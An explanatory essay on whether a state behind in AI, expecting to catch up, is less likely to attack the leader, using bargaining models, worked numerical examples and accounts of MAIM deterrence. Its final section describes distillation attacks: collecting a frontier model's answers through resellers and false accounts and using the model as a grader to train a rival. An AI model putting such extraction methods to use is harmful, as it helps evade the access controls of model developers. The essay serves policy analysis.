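# Does the expectation of catching up in AI make a lagging state less likely to attack the leader?

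## Why might a state that is behind in AI attack the leader?

The United States and China have the world's two most advanced artificial intelligence industries, with Chinese developers some months behind American ones. Both governments see AI as a source of economic and military power, and strategists have begun to ask whether the competition could turn violent. Much of their worry concerns the lagging state. If its leaders believed that the rival was about to build AI that would let it dominate them permanently, they might use force to stop it while they still could.

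A lagging state might not attack because it expects to catch up. A government that thinks it will have the same AI within a year, by copying it, stealing it or developing it independently, has less to fear from a rival that gets there first. How much this expectation reduces its fear depends on what it was afraid the rival would do.

### Dominance through AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take superintelligence to mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that can do AI research helps to build a better researcher, which can then do the same. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum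 and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of that loop.

The lagging state's leaders would worry that superintelligence might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions several ways powerful AI might produce one, including new weapons, devastating cyberattacks and an end to nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War.

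The danger depends on the capability gap, the difference in what the two sides' AI can do at one moment, rather than on any single model release. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme. The same lag in time can mean a small capability gap or a large one, depending on the pace of progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower in AI development, starts the follower six months behind. At an ordinary pace, six months might mean one generation of models. If AI were speeding up research tenfold, it would mean five years of progress at the old pace. The model also distinguishes the calendar lag (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the catch-up time (how many months the leader could stop work and still be ahead). The two differ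 when the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress.

Patell and Guest doubt that private ownership of American AI weakens a lagging state's fear of the United States, even though companies have no armies. The US government already buys AI from these companies for military use, and foreign governments may assume the ties are closer than they are. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the result as evidence about American state power.

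Nobody knows whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle. To dictate terms to China, the United States would have to disable nearly all of China's warheads before they could be launched, and Delaney notes that China can protect its command systems from cyberattack by keeping them off outside networks. Even a mostly successful attempt could leave China with dozens of warheads for retaliation. But a government can go to war over a danger that does not exist. Patell and Guest argue that the risk of extreme action against the United States may rise if rivals merely perceive American AI as a severe enough threat.

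Disbelief can also prevent an attack. Even if superintelligence really would bring dominance, the prospect won't provoke a state whose leaders think it is science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to think that. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), adds that, on most accounts, Chinese experts for now do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. China's calm is therefore weak evidence that the prospect of catching up keeps it from attacking, because it may not believe in the threat.

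### Why a promise from the leader would not help

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes two motives for attacking first. In a pre-emptive attack, the state believes its enemy is about to strike and would rather go first than second, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. In a preventive attack, no enemy attack is imminent, but the state expects the balance of power to move against it and would rather fight sooner than later. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq is the standard example. International law accepts true pre-emption as self-defence but usually rejects prevention. An attack on American data centres to stop superintelligence would be preventive, although Delaney and other writers on AI often call it pre-emptive.

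War harms both sides, so rational governments should be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that they can fail to do so because of a commitment problem, in which a state that will be much stronger later cannot credibly promise today not to use that strength.

Fearon's example is Europe in 1914. Russia's army was growing, and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans even if it never attacked. Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary, might not have survived the resulting unrest at home. Russia's leaders had good reason to promise moderation, since the promise might have averted a war, but no higher authority could enforce it. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to concede a little more, which would have tempted Russia to ask for it. Everyone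 could foresee this, so the promise was worthless. Fearon does not claim that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

In Fearon's account, the danger of war remains even when neither side is mistaken or wicked and each understands the other's motives perfectly. The weaker state also need not expect an invasion. RAND describes the first striker as a state that thinks an enemy attack is, or may be, inevitable, whereas Fearon's declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Fearon's account fits a China facing American superintelligence rather well, because China's leaders could fear decades of taking orders without expecting an American attack. Decline here is relative to the rival, so China's position could worsen even if its AI improved every year.

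Superintelligence would make the commitment problem unusually severe. States ordinarily keep promises partly because others can punish them for cheating, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little punishment to fear. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change as well as power. A rival might believe that the current American president is benign but doubt that the next one will be, or that anyone would stay benign with that much power within reach. Delaney considers having the United States add a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments to its AI systems' governing rules, but suspects that the US government would be reluctant to restrict itself.

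Fearon suggests that a rising state may avoid being attacked, without having to be trusted, if it can hand over some of the sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let the others gain some too, as an example of this. The spread of AI from a leader to a follower could have a similar effect without the leader's consent. This is the best theoretical reason to take the catch-up argument seriously.

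### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a theory of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their theory, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, and knowing this deters every state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that rivals have cause to act whether or not the leader can control its superintelligence, because the leader would threaten their survival if it kept control and the AI itself would threaten everyone's if it didn't.

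Delaney restates the proposal as a chain of three premises, with the United States as leader and China as the state that might attack:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and no other country has anything similar.
2. China will therefore act to prevent it.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the world is already heading for this kind of standoff, and they recommend that governments make it more stable. Mazarr objects to the nuclear analogy. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, whereas striking first is the policy under MAIM.

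The attacks under discussion range from the nearly routine to the catastrophic. Delaney's list starts with cyberattacks on data centres and on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Next comes untraceable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections. More severe options are assassinating leading researchers, conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies, small nuclear strikes, and finally nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* adds chip factories and research facilities to the targets. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the proponents of MAIM keep physical strikes as a last resort, after covert sabotage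 and open cyberattacks.

An AI race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that the race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war. Delaney thinks that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would, in turn, make strikes on American soil seem less outlandish.

Deciding to sabotage the leader, through covert or limited action short of war, is different from deciding to start a war. Cyberattacks between rivals are already normal, but no nuclear power has bombed another's civilian computing industry. An expectation of catching up that is strong enough to keep a government from launching missiles might not stop it from damaging a training run. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms, which is consistent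 with a substantial risk of sabotage.

### The fast-follower argument

A fast follower waits for someone else to make a breakthrough, then reproduces it soon afterwards, usually at lower cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reports that observers call China's AI plan "fast follow". It says the plan begins with a long effort to catch up in chip production, and predicts that China will do best in applying AI across its economy.

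Delaney suggests that one reason China might not attack is that it expects to copy American advances quickly. If AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can keep stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) deep into a period of very rapid progress, a large American lead may never develop. Without a large lead, the United States would have no decisive strategic advantage for China to prevent. China could therefore believe that a lone American superintelligence would be a disaster and still hold back, because it doesn't expect the United States to be the only country with one for long.

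Delaney adds, as a counterpoint, that China has less compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI) and may fall behind even with the same models. If both sides had identical weights but one had ten times as many chips, that side could run ten times as many copies, all doing research or writing cyberattacks. Even a perfect theft of the weights would leave most of that disadvantage in place. Fast-following is also only one of Delaney's reasons for restraint. The others include fear of escalation, the lack of any clear red line, and the strangeness, by present norms, of bombing a rival's data centres. There is a separate dispute about whether the attacks would work.

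Patell and Guest make the same point from the American side. They ask what the United States would have to do to convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them, and they observe that this is easier if rivals see the advantage as temporary. A rival might expect to catch up in AI eventually, or to gain some other kind of strength. American assurances would then have to hold only until that happened. The idea of a temporary advantage fits awkwardly with Patell and Guest's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as one that its holder can sustain indefinitely. They must mean a very large lead that the rival expects to overcome.

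These arguments make different predictions. In Delaney's version, the lagging state does not fear domination because it expects to stay so close behind that the leader never gets the chance to dominate it. This requires the gap to stay small throughout, which is a demanding condition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stolen weights can erase a lead, but also that an intelligence explosion could still create a decisive one. Delaney's version also doesn't address the other fear that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to rivals, which is that the leader will lose control of its AI. Having a copy six months later would not reassure a Chinese government worried about the Americans losing control of theirs.

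In Patell and Guest's version, the lagging state still faces a dangerous period, but a shorter one. It accepts that it will be exposed for some months or years, and bets that the leader won't do anything irreversible in that time. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race to AGI to the expectation that the first mover's advantage will be both overwhelming and enduring. A state that expects to catch up can accept that the advantage would be overwhelming but deny that it would last. Its restraint then depends on how quickly the leader could lock in the lead, for instance by crippling the follower's AI programme. Expecting to catch up in twelve months wouldn't reassure the follower if the leader could lock in its lead in three.

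Catching up can also be a cheaper way than force to deal with the same danger. Even a badly frightened state may put its effort into spying and research, because they cost less than a war with a nuclear power. This version of the argument is the least demanding, because it needs only a decent chance of catching up, but it could also backfire most easily. A government can attack while trying to catch up, and delaying the leader is more useful to a state that can use the time. Delaney defines a successful attack as one that sets American AI back by at least six months. That delay might let a country six months behind draw level, whereas a country with no AI industry would gain only the six months. So an expectation of catching up could discourage open war while making sabotage more attractive.

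This reasoning would also apply to the United States if it were behind China, but it assumes that the lagging state has some way to catch up. Russia may not have one. Delaney suggests that Moscow could have more reason than Beijing to attack AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russian developers could download open-weight models, which Chinese companies and others publish for anyone to use, but Russia would then depend on how fast those publishers progressed and whether they kept releasing their models. If the expectation of catching up does restrain states, a Russian government that took superintelligence seriously would have less of that restraint than a Chinese government with the same fears.

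## How does an expected catch-up change the decision to attack?

Whether a lagging state attacks when it expects to catch up depends on how much it would lose by being behind, how long that loss would last and how much it would lose by attacking. Political scientists built models that compare these quantities to explain wars over rising powers and the spread of nuclear weapons. The best-known models assume that a state that falls behind stays behind, so they need some adjusting to fit a state that catches up quickly.

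### When bargaining fails

Fearon's commitment problem doesn't turn every expected shift in power into a war, because the rising state can make concessions now, before it grows stronger. Powell (2006), a political scientist who generalised Fearon's model, worked out when those concessions are too small to keep the peace. Two states divide a stream of benefits, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in total each year. State 1 is about to grow stronger and state 2 relatively weaker, so in an AI race state 1 is the leading state and state 2 the lagging one. They fight if

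δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where

- M₁(t) is what the leading state could secure for itself by fighting in year t, and M₁(t+1) is what it could secure by fighting a year later;
- M₂(t) is what the lagging state could secure by fighting in year t;
- B is the present value of everything there is to divide, this year and in all later years;
- δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now.

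War destroys part of what the two states are dividing, so together they save that part by not fighting. War follows when the leading state's power grows by more in a year than this saving.

The lagging state attacks if fighting today is worth more to it than the best deal the leading state can credibly offer. The leading state can give up all of this year's benefits. For later years, it can credibly offer only what remains after it takes the share it could win by force, because everyone knows it would not settle for less.

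Suppose a benefit of 1 a year for ever is worth 20 today, using a discount factor of 0.95. War would destroy a fifth of the benefits, and each side has an even chance of winning, so each could expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 by fighting now. If AI is going to raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent next year, the leader could then expect to get 14.4 by force, and the most it can credibly offer today is 1 + 0.95 × (20 − 14.4), or about 6.3. That is less than 8, so the lagging state does better by attacking. If the leader's chance were going to rise only to 70 percent, it could offer about 9.4, and the lagging state would have no reason to attack.

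The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war rose from 50 to 90 percent over eight years, by five points a year. The lagging state would end up as weak as after a sudden breakthrough, but the condition for war would never hold, because the leader's gain in power in any one year would not exceed the losses that peace avoids.

For very patient states, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the leader's chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points for the condition to hold. If war destroys half or more, the condition cannot hold, because the chance would have to rise by more than 100 points. In this model, a government that expected a nuclear war to destroy most of what it was fighting for would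 not start one, however far behind it expected to fall.

The result also depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version, the rising state makes a demand each year and its rival can only accept or fight. If war costs the lagging state 2 units, as in the numbers above, war occurs in Fearon's version when the leader's chance of winning rises from 50 percent to just 54 percent, while Powell's condition requires a rise to about 79 percent. Fearon's threshold is lower because a leader that makes all the demands can also exploit its rival's fear of war, which leaves the rival with less in later years. A state with superintelligence would probably be able to make all the demands, which is a reason to take Fearon's more pessimistic version seriously.

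### A worked example with catching up

In both models, the balance of power shifts once and permanently. But a state that expects to catch up expects the shift to reverse, and a temporary loss of power is much easier to bear than a permanent one. The following example illustrates this with made-up numbers.

Being behind costs the lagging state 0.3 a year, where 1 is again the yearly value of everything in dispute. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing 0.3 every year for ever is worth 0.3/0.05 = 6 today. Losing it for only two years is worth 0.3 + 0.285 = 0.585, or about a tenth as much. An attack costs 2 whether it works or not. Half the time it works and averts the whole loss, and the other half it changes nothing. The lagging state thinks it will catch up after two years with probability p, and otherwise never. It attacks if

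0.5 × [0.585p + 6(1 − p)] > 2

which is true when p is below about 0.37.

| Chance of catching up | Expected gain from attacking | Worth a cost of 2? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.29 | No |
| 90% | 0.56 | No |
| 70% | 1.10 | No |
| 50% | 1.65 | No |
| 40% | 1.92 | No |
| 35% | 2.05 | Yes |
| 0% | 3.00 | Yes |

Every ten-point fall in confidence adds the same 0.27 to the gain from attacking, but the decision changes only at the threshold. A lagging state whose confidence drops from 90 to 60 percent still holds back, while a drop from 40 to 35 percent, which might come from a single intelligence report, leads it to attack. The leader therefore can't tell from past peace how close the lagging state is to the threshold. No government calculates this precisely, so in practice an attack would become a serious option over a range of confidence, and outsiders would have trouble locating that range.

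The threshold depends heavily on the cost of attacking. If an attack cost 1 instead of 2, the lagging state would need to be 74 percent confident of catching up before it held back. If the cost were 3 or more, it would never attack, even with no hope of catching up. Sabotage that cost 0.2 and again had an even chance of working would be worth doing even if catching up were certain, because the expected gain would still be 0.29. This supports the suspicion that expecting to catch up deters governments from war much more than from sabotage.

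The expected waiting time has a modest effect on the threshold. If catching up took five years instead of two, the threshold would rise from 37 to 43 percent, and at ten years it would be 56 percent. The lagging state in this example mainly fears never catching up, and a few extra years of loss are small by comparison. The calculation holds the yearly loss at 0.3, but the loss would grow if the capability gap widened during the wait.

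A more patient government has more reason to attack here, because it gives more weight to losses in the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the permanent loss would be worth only 3, and half of that would be less than the cost of attacking.

### If the leader can make its lead permanent

The example so far leaves out the risk that the leader locks in its lead before the lagging state catches up. Let λ be the probability of such a lock-in during the lag. The lagging state then escapes permanent loss only if it catches up and the leader has not locked in its lead first, so p in the formula becomes p(1 − λ).

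Without lock-in, a government that is 90 percent sure it can reproduce the breakthrough within two years is well above the 0.37 threshold below which it would attack. With lock-in, it attacks once 0.9(1 − λ) falls below 0.37, which happens when λ exceeds about 0.59. Even a government that is certain of catching up attacks once λ exceeds about 0.63, so technical confidence does not rule out an attack driven by fear of lock-in. At 50 percent confidence, the government attacks once λ exceeds about 0.26.

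The possibility of lock-in also makes the length of the lag important again. A 59 percent chance of lock-in over two years is equivalent to slightly under 4 percent each month. If the lag were six months, the lagging state could tolerate a monthly chance of nearly 15 percent before attacking. A short lag therefore reassures the lagging state mainly by giving the leader less time to do something irreversible, and only slightly by shortening the period of loss.

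Multiplying p by (1 − λ) treats the two probabilities as independent, but they may not be. A surge in AI research that let the leader lock in its lead could also make the lead harder to close. A lagging state that came to believe in such a surge would lower its estimate of p and raise its estimate of λ at the same time, and could cross the threshold quickly.

Without lock-in, a lagging state that begins to doubt that it will catch up can still attack later, so it loses little by waiting for better information. If lock-in is possible, the state has a deadline for attacking, and it may not know when that deadline is.

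### How new weapons spread

A state doesn't know in advance when it or its rival will master a technology. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) includes this uncertainty in a bargaining model. In each round, a state has some chance of acquiring a new military technology, which would shift the balance of power. Once one state has it, the other becomes at least as likely as before to get it, because it gains the advantages that fast followers rely on: it knows that the technology works and can try to steal it.

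Bas and Coe find that, before either state has the technology, the risk of war depends on how much the expected shift in power favours one side. The state that expects to be weakened may attack even though its rival doesn't have the technology yet. Suppose the United States would have an even chance of winning a war today, a 90 percent chance if it alone had superintelligence, a 10 percent chance if only China had it, and an even chance if both did. If the United States has a 30 percent chance of getting superintelligence next year and China has a 10 percent chance, the expected shift is 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.08 in America's favour. If China's chance is 25 percent, the expected shift is only 0.02. In the model, with a discount factor of 0.95, China attacks in the first case if war would do little enough damage, but in the second case it wouldn't attack even if war did no damage.

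A close competitor holds back partly because it might arrive first or at almost the same time as the leader. A state that could only copy the leader would not have this reason for restraint, which differs somewhat from the usual fast-follower argument.

Once one state has acquired the technology, the incentives reverse. The lagging state has good reason to wait, because it expects its position to improve as the technology spreads, but the leader may fight to keep its monopoly. Bas and Coe find this more likely when the coming shift is large, likely and durable, so a rival's imminent and lasting catch-up would provoke the leader. Consistent with this, Burdette and Demelash judge that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than war to prevent one.

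The risk that the leader will attack also affects the lagging state's decision. Bas and Coe show that a state has more reason to attack early if it expects a war later anyway. For example, China might be confident of copying an American breakthrough but also expect the United States to attack before China could finish. In the worked example, the chance of such an attack succeeding would count towards λ. China's confidence in catching up would then do little to restrain it, because the United States would share that confidence.

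Bas and Coe use the Six-Day War of 1967 as their example of a war that began before either side had a nuclear weapon. Israel was much closer to a bomb than Egypt, which gave Egypt a reason to attack before Israel had one. Some historians argue that Israel took Egyptian troop movements in the Sinai as preparation for a strike on its nuclear site at Dimona, and attacked first. Bas and Coe acknowledge that other historians dispute this account. If the account is right, the leading state started the war because it believed the lagging state was about to attack.

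Bas and Coe find that when a rival's progress makes success more likely each year, a state worried about it may put off a preventive war until success looks close, because wars are costly and the rival may fail. The risk is that the rival succeeds earlier than expected, before the state has attacked. Their result is about a state guarding a monopoly, but the same reasoning should apply to a lagging state watching a leader approach superintelligence. The lagging state could therefore remain at peace today while intending to attack later.

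The second result is that ignorance about a technology makes war less likely. Most inventions change the balance of power only a little, so a state with no idea what comes next should expect a modest effect. Bas and Coe contrast such a state with Egypt and Israel, which had watched nuclear weapons transform other countries' positions. No state has watched a rival acquire superintelligence. A government that thinks superintelligence might bring total dominance but probably won't expects to lose less if a rival acquires it than a government that is sure it will, so it has less reason to attack.

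In Bas and Coe's model, a state can make its advantage permanent only by fighting and winning, and the technology can keep spreading as long as there is peace. But writers who fear superintelligence think it could give its owner ways to stay ahead without a war. If they are right, the state without the technology could not count on catching up by waiting.

### Uncertainty about the rival's progress

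Bas and Coe treat the arrival of the technology as a matter of chance, but building superintelligence would be a choice, and a rival might deter a state from building it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study power shifts that result from a state's decision to invest in military strength. In their model, peace holds if the rival can see the investment perfectly, because the state knows that a large and rapid build-up would provoke a preventive war and doesn't attempt one. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the build-up before the rival finds out. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of a build-up.

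The chance of catching up affects how sure a lagging state must be that the leader has made a secret breakthrough before it attacks. Suppose a government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of catching up if there has been no breakthrough, and a 10 percent chance if there has. With the payoffs from the worked example, it attacks once it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 66 percent likely. It could therefore start a war while believing there was a one-in-three chance that no breakthrough had happened. If it instead put its chance of catching up after a breakthrough at 50 percent, it would not attack even if it were certain there had been one.

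Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* assumes that states estimate power shifts from past and present capabilities, whereas standard models assume that states foresee them. Commitment problems still cause wars in that model, but less often than the standard models predict. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about general trends makes a state less sure that it faces a decline worth fighting over, while suspicion that a particular rival is hiding something can have the opposite effect. AI involves both, and I know of no formal result that shows which effect would dominate.

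### Models of the AI race

Several researchers have modelled the AI race directly, but mostly to ask whether states will take risks with safety. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first but exposes both to a shared catastrophe. The game ends once one country develops AGI, so the other never builds its own, though it receives a smaller payoff as the technology spreads.

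That smaller payoff is the nearest thing in the model to catching up, and its size affects whether countries race. Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, the expected harm from the shared danger is 1, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of winning. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The improvement is worth 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6, which is more than the expected harm, so both countries race. If being second were worth 6, the improvement would be worth only 0.8. Mutual caution and mutual racing would then both be stable, and the countries would need a way to settle on caution.

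So the better second place is, the less reason a country has to race. The lagging country should also have less reason to attack, because it would be fighting over the difference between first and second place. Abraham and colleagues' model can't confirm this, because neither country in it can attack. Abraham and colleagues leave to future work the possibility of a real second-mover advantage, in which the lagging country benefits from the leader's efforts.

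*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does model attacks. In its basic game, the United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding either "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. Risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. The sabotage result fits the worked example, where even a state that is certain to catch up benefits from attacking if the drawbacks are small enough.

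*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, has the most explicit model of catching up. Two states advance by chance through three levels of technical knowledge over time, so the one behind can draw level or overtake. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but if the state hasn't fully mastered the technology, it also raises the risk of a disaster that harms both states.

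In this model, a lagging state's behavior depends on how hostile it is and how far behind it is. If its hostility is moderate, or it has little chance of winning, it doesn't gamble on a risky deployment unless it catches up. If it is both hostile and fairly capable, it gambles while behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is losing but close enough that cutting a corner might still win the race, while runners who are far behind give up.

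This result differs from the worked example, in which the state with no hope of catching up is the most dangerous, because the states have different options. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a lagging state can only deploy its own technology, and a state with no hope of catching up has nothing worth deploying. If it also had missiles or a capable cyber force, it would no longer have to accept defeat. A state that could still catch up might gamble on unsafe AI, while one with no prospects in AI might consider force. In their model, catching up also has a benefit unrelated to war, because a hostile rival that has drawn level has less reason to be reckless.

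In their model, if the leader alone reaches the highest level of knowledge, it deploys and wins at once, so the follower can catch up only before then. In their numerical examples, each state has a 25 percent chance per period of moving up a level. If the leader is one level from mastery and the follower is one level behind the leader, the follower has about a 43 percent chance of drawing level before the leader finishes, as long as neither deploys early. Abraham and colleagues also end the game when one country succeeds. In the terms of the worked example, both papers set λ to 1 after the breakthrough, meaning that nobody can copy the winner in time. Neither can therefore be used to test whether a state would hold back because it expected to copy the winner.

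### What the simple example leaves out

The worked example takes p as given, but p is the lagging state's own estimate, and the leader may badly misjudge that estimate. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War shows why such a mistake is hard to correct. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at about even. Japan had good intelligence and a better plan than the Russians realised, but it couldn't convince them of its chances without revealing how it meant to win, which would have made winning harder.

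A lagging state that expects to catch up by stealing model weights can't reassure the leader by revealing its plan, because the leader would then block the theft. The leader may therefore think its rival is more desperate than it is, and prepare for an attack that isn't coming. A leader could also wrongly assume from its rival's impressive public models that the rival is confident, when the rival's own experts are telling their government that the gap can no longer be closed.

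Domestic politics can change the size of the loss. The example treats each country as a single decision-maker. Fearon made the same simplification, though he insisted that irrationality and domestic politics matter in real wars. Rulers who expected to lose power under foreign domination might count being behind as a loss of 1 a year, even if the country as a whole lost only 0.3. With the other numbers unchanged, they would attack unless they were at least 89 percent confident of catching up. Rulers who expected to lose office over a failed attack would be less willing to attack, because they would count the harm from failure as greater than 2.

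The example also assumes that the leader offers its rival no concessions. If the leader immediately handed over concessions worth 0.5, or half of one year's disputed benefits, the threshold would fall from 37 to about 18 percent, because the lagging state would lose them by attacking. The concessions work because they are immediate, whereas a promise of fair treatment in ten years would run into the commitment problem.

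Concessions get harder when the thing conceded is itself a source of power, as advanced chips or access to a leading model would be. But Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargaining over territory that confers military strength never go to war, provided each small transfer changes the odds of victory only slightly. One side concedes a little at a time and never reaches a point where fighting is better. If this carries over to AI, gradual shifts in computing power should be less dangerous than their total size suggests. The result would not cover a single breakthrough that changed the odds all at once.

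Finally, the example counts only the harm from a rival's power, not the fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. Suppose the lagging government thinks the leader's project has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything the two states are dividing, which would be a loss of 20. If a successful attack would also remove this danger, the government holds back only if it is at least about 70 percent confident of catching up, rather than 37 percent. If it puts the chance of disaster above roughly 18 percent, it attacks even if it is certain to catch up.

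These figures assume that stopping the leader would make the world safe. If the attacking government intended to build the same AI a year or two later, it would only replace an American risk with one of its own, and it might be in a greater hurry. Fear of the technology itself is a strong reason to attack mainly for a government that is willing to give the technology up, or that trusts its own engineers far more than its rival's.

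## By which routes could a lagging state reproduce a rival's breakthrough?

How confident a government should be of catching up depends on the route it plans to use. Its developers can train their own models on the leader's outputs, download models that others have published, or work out the breakthrough themselves, and its spies can steal from the leader's laboratories. The leader can block some of these routes much more easily than others. A lagging state that relies on an easily blocked route should be less confident than its record of keeping up would suggest.

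### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, and a lagging state's developers can do the same with a rival's model if they can access it.

The lagging state's developers start by writing prompts that cover the skill they want, such as fixing software bugs, and send them to the rival's model, the teacher. They store the answers, preferably with the reasoning, because a model can learn more from a worked solution than from a final number. Then they filter out bad answers. They can run code to see whether it works, compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and have another model score anything harder to check. Finally, they train their own model, the student, on the remaining answers. For each word of an answer, the student assigns a probability p to that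 word based on everything before it, and training adjusts the student's weights to raise p. The usual measure of error is −log p, averaged over all the words. If training raises the probability of a word from 0.1 to 0.5, the error for that word falls from 2.3 to 0.69.

The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, do this using a marking scheme. DeepSeek could then train its own model by trial and error, with Claude's marks as the reward. Developers can also have the teacher model write tens of thousands of practice tasks for this kind of training.

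Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents to see how widespread distillation is. The review, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation is moving from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate the process and specialist workers to prepare the training material. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the government documents don't tell companies to distil American models.

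One of the papers, from November 2024, shows how little data the technique can need. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed two months earlier. Translating them with a smaller OpenAI model gave the researchers 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little further on these examples. Alibaba had already trained the model on trillions of words, which gave it most of the knowledge it needed, so the examples mainly taught it to reason at length. A state without a good model of its own would have gained much less from the same answers.

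A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on a model's answers appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a hard answer once and can reuse it in training as often as they like.

In its 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek measured how much a weaker model gains by learning from a stronger one. Its engineers trained a mid-sized Qwen model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, after which it solved 47 percent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When they trained the same model on R1's solutions instead, it solved 72.6 percent, much closer to R1's own 79.8 percent but still below it. These results cover one test and one size of model, and longer trial-and-error training might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

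Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power, according to AsiaOne. It also works only on models the leader lets outsiders use. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A state that relied only on distillation could expect to stay close behind the leader but would have little prospect of passing it. It would therefore lack the reason for restraint that a close competitor has in Bas and Coe's model.

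A lagging developer can start collecting a new model's answers almost immediately. Anthropic released a new version of Claude while it was watching a campaign by another Chinese company, MiniMax, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Training, testing and releasing a product takes longer, probably weeks at best and months for a flagship model.

Closing this route is up to the companies that own the teacher models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers have used resellers and false accounts. The company says it now looks for patterns typical of bulk extraction, checks customers' identities more strictly, shares information with other laboratories, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training. That last measure may also make the answers worse for paying customers.

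One company's defences also achieve little if its competitors' models are still easy to copy. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, responded by distilling from Google and Meta, whose newest models were attractive substitutes. To close this route, every American company with a model near the frontier would have to guard it about equally well.

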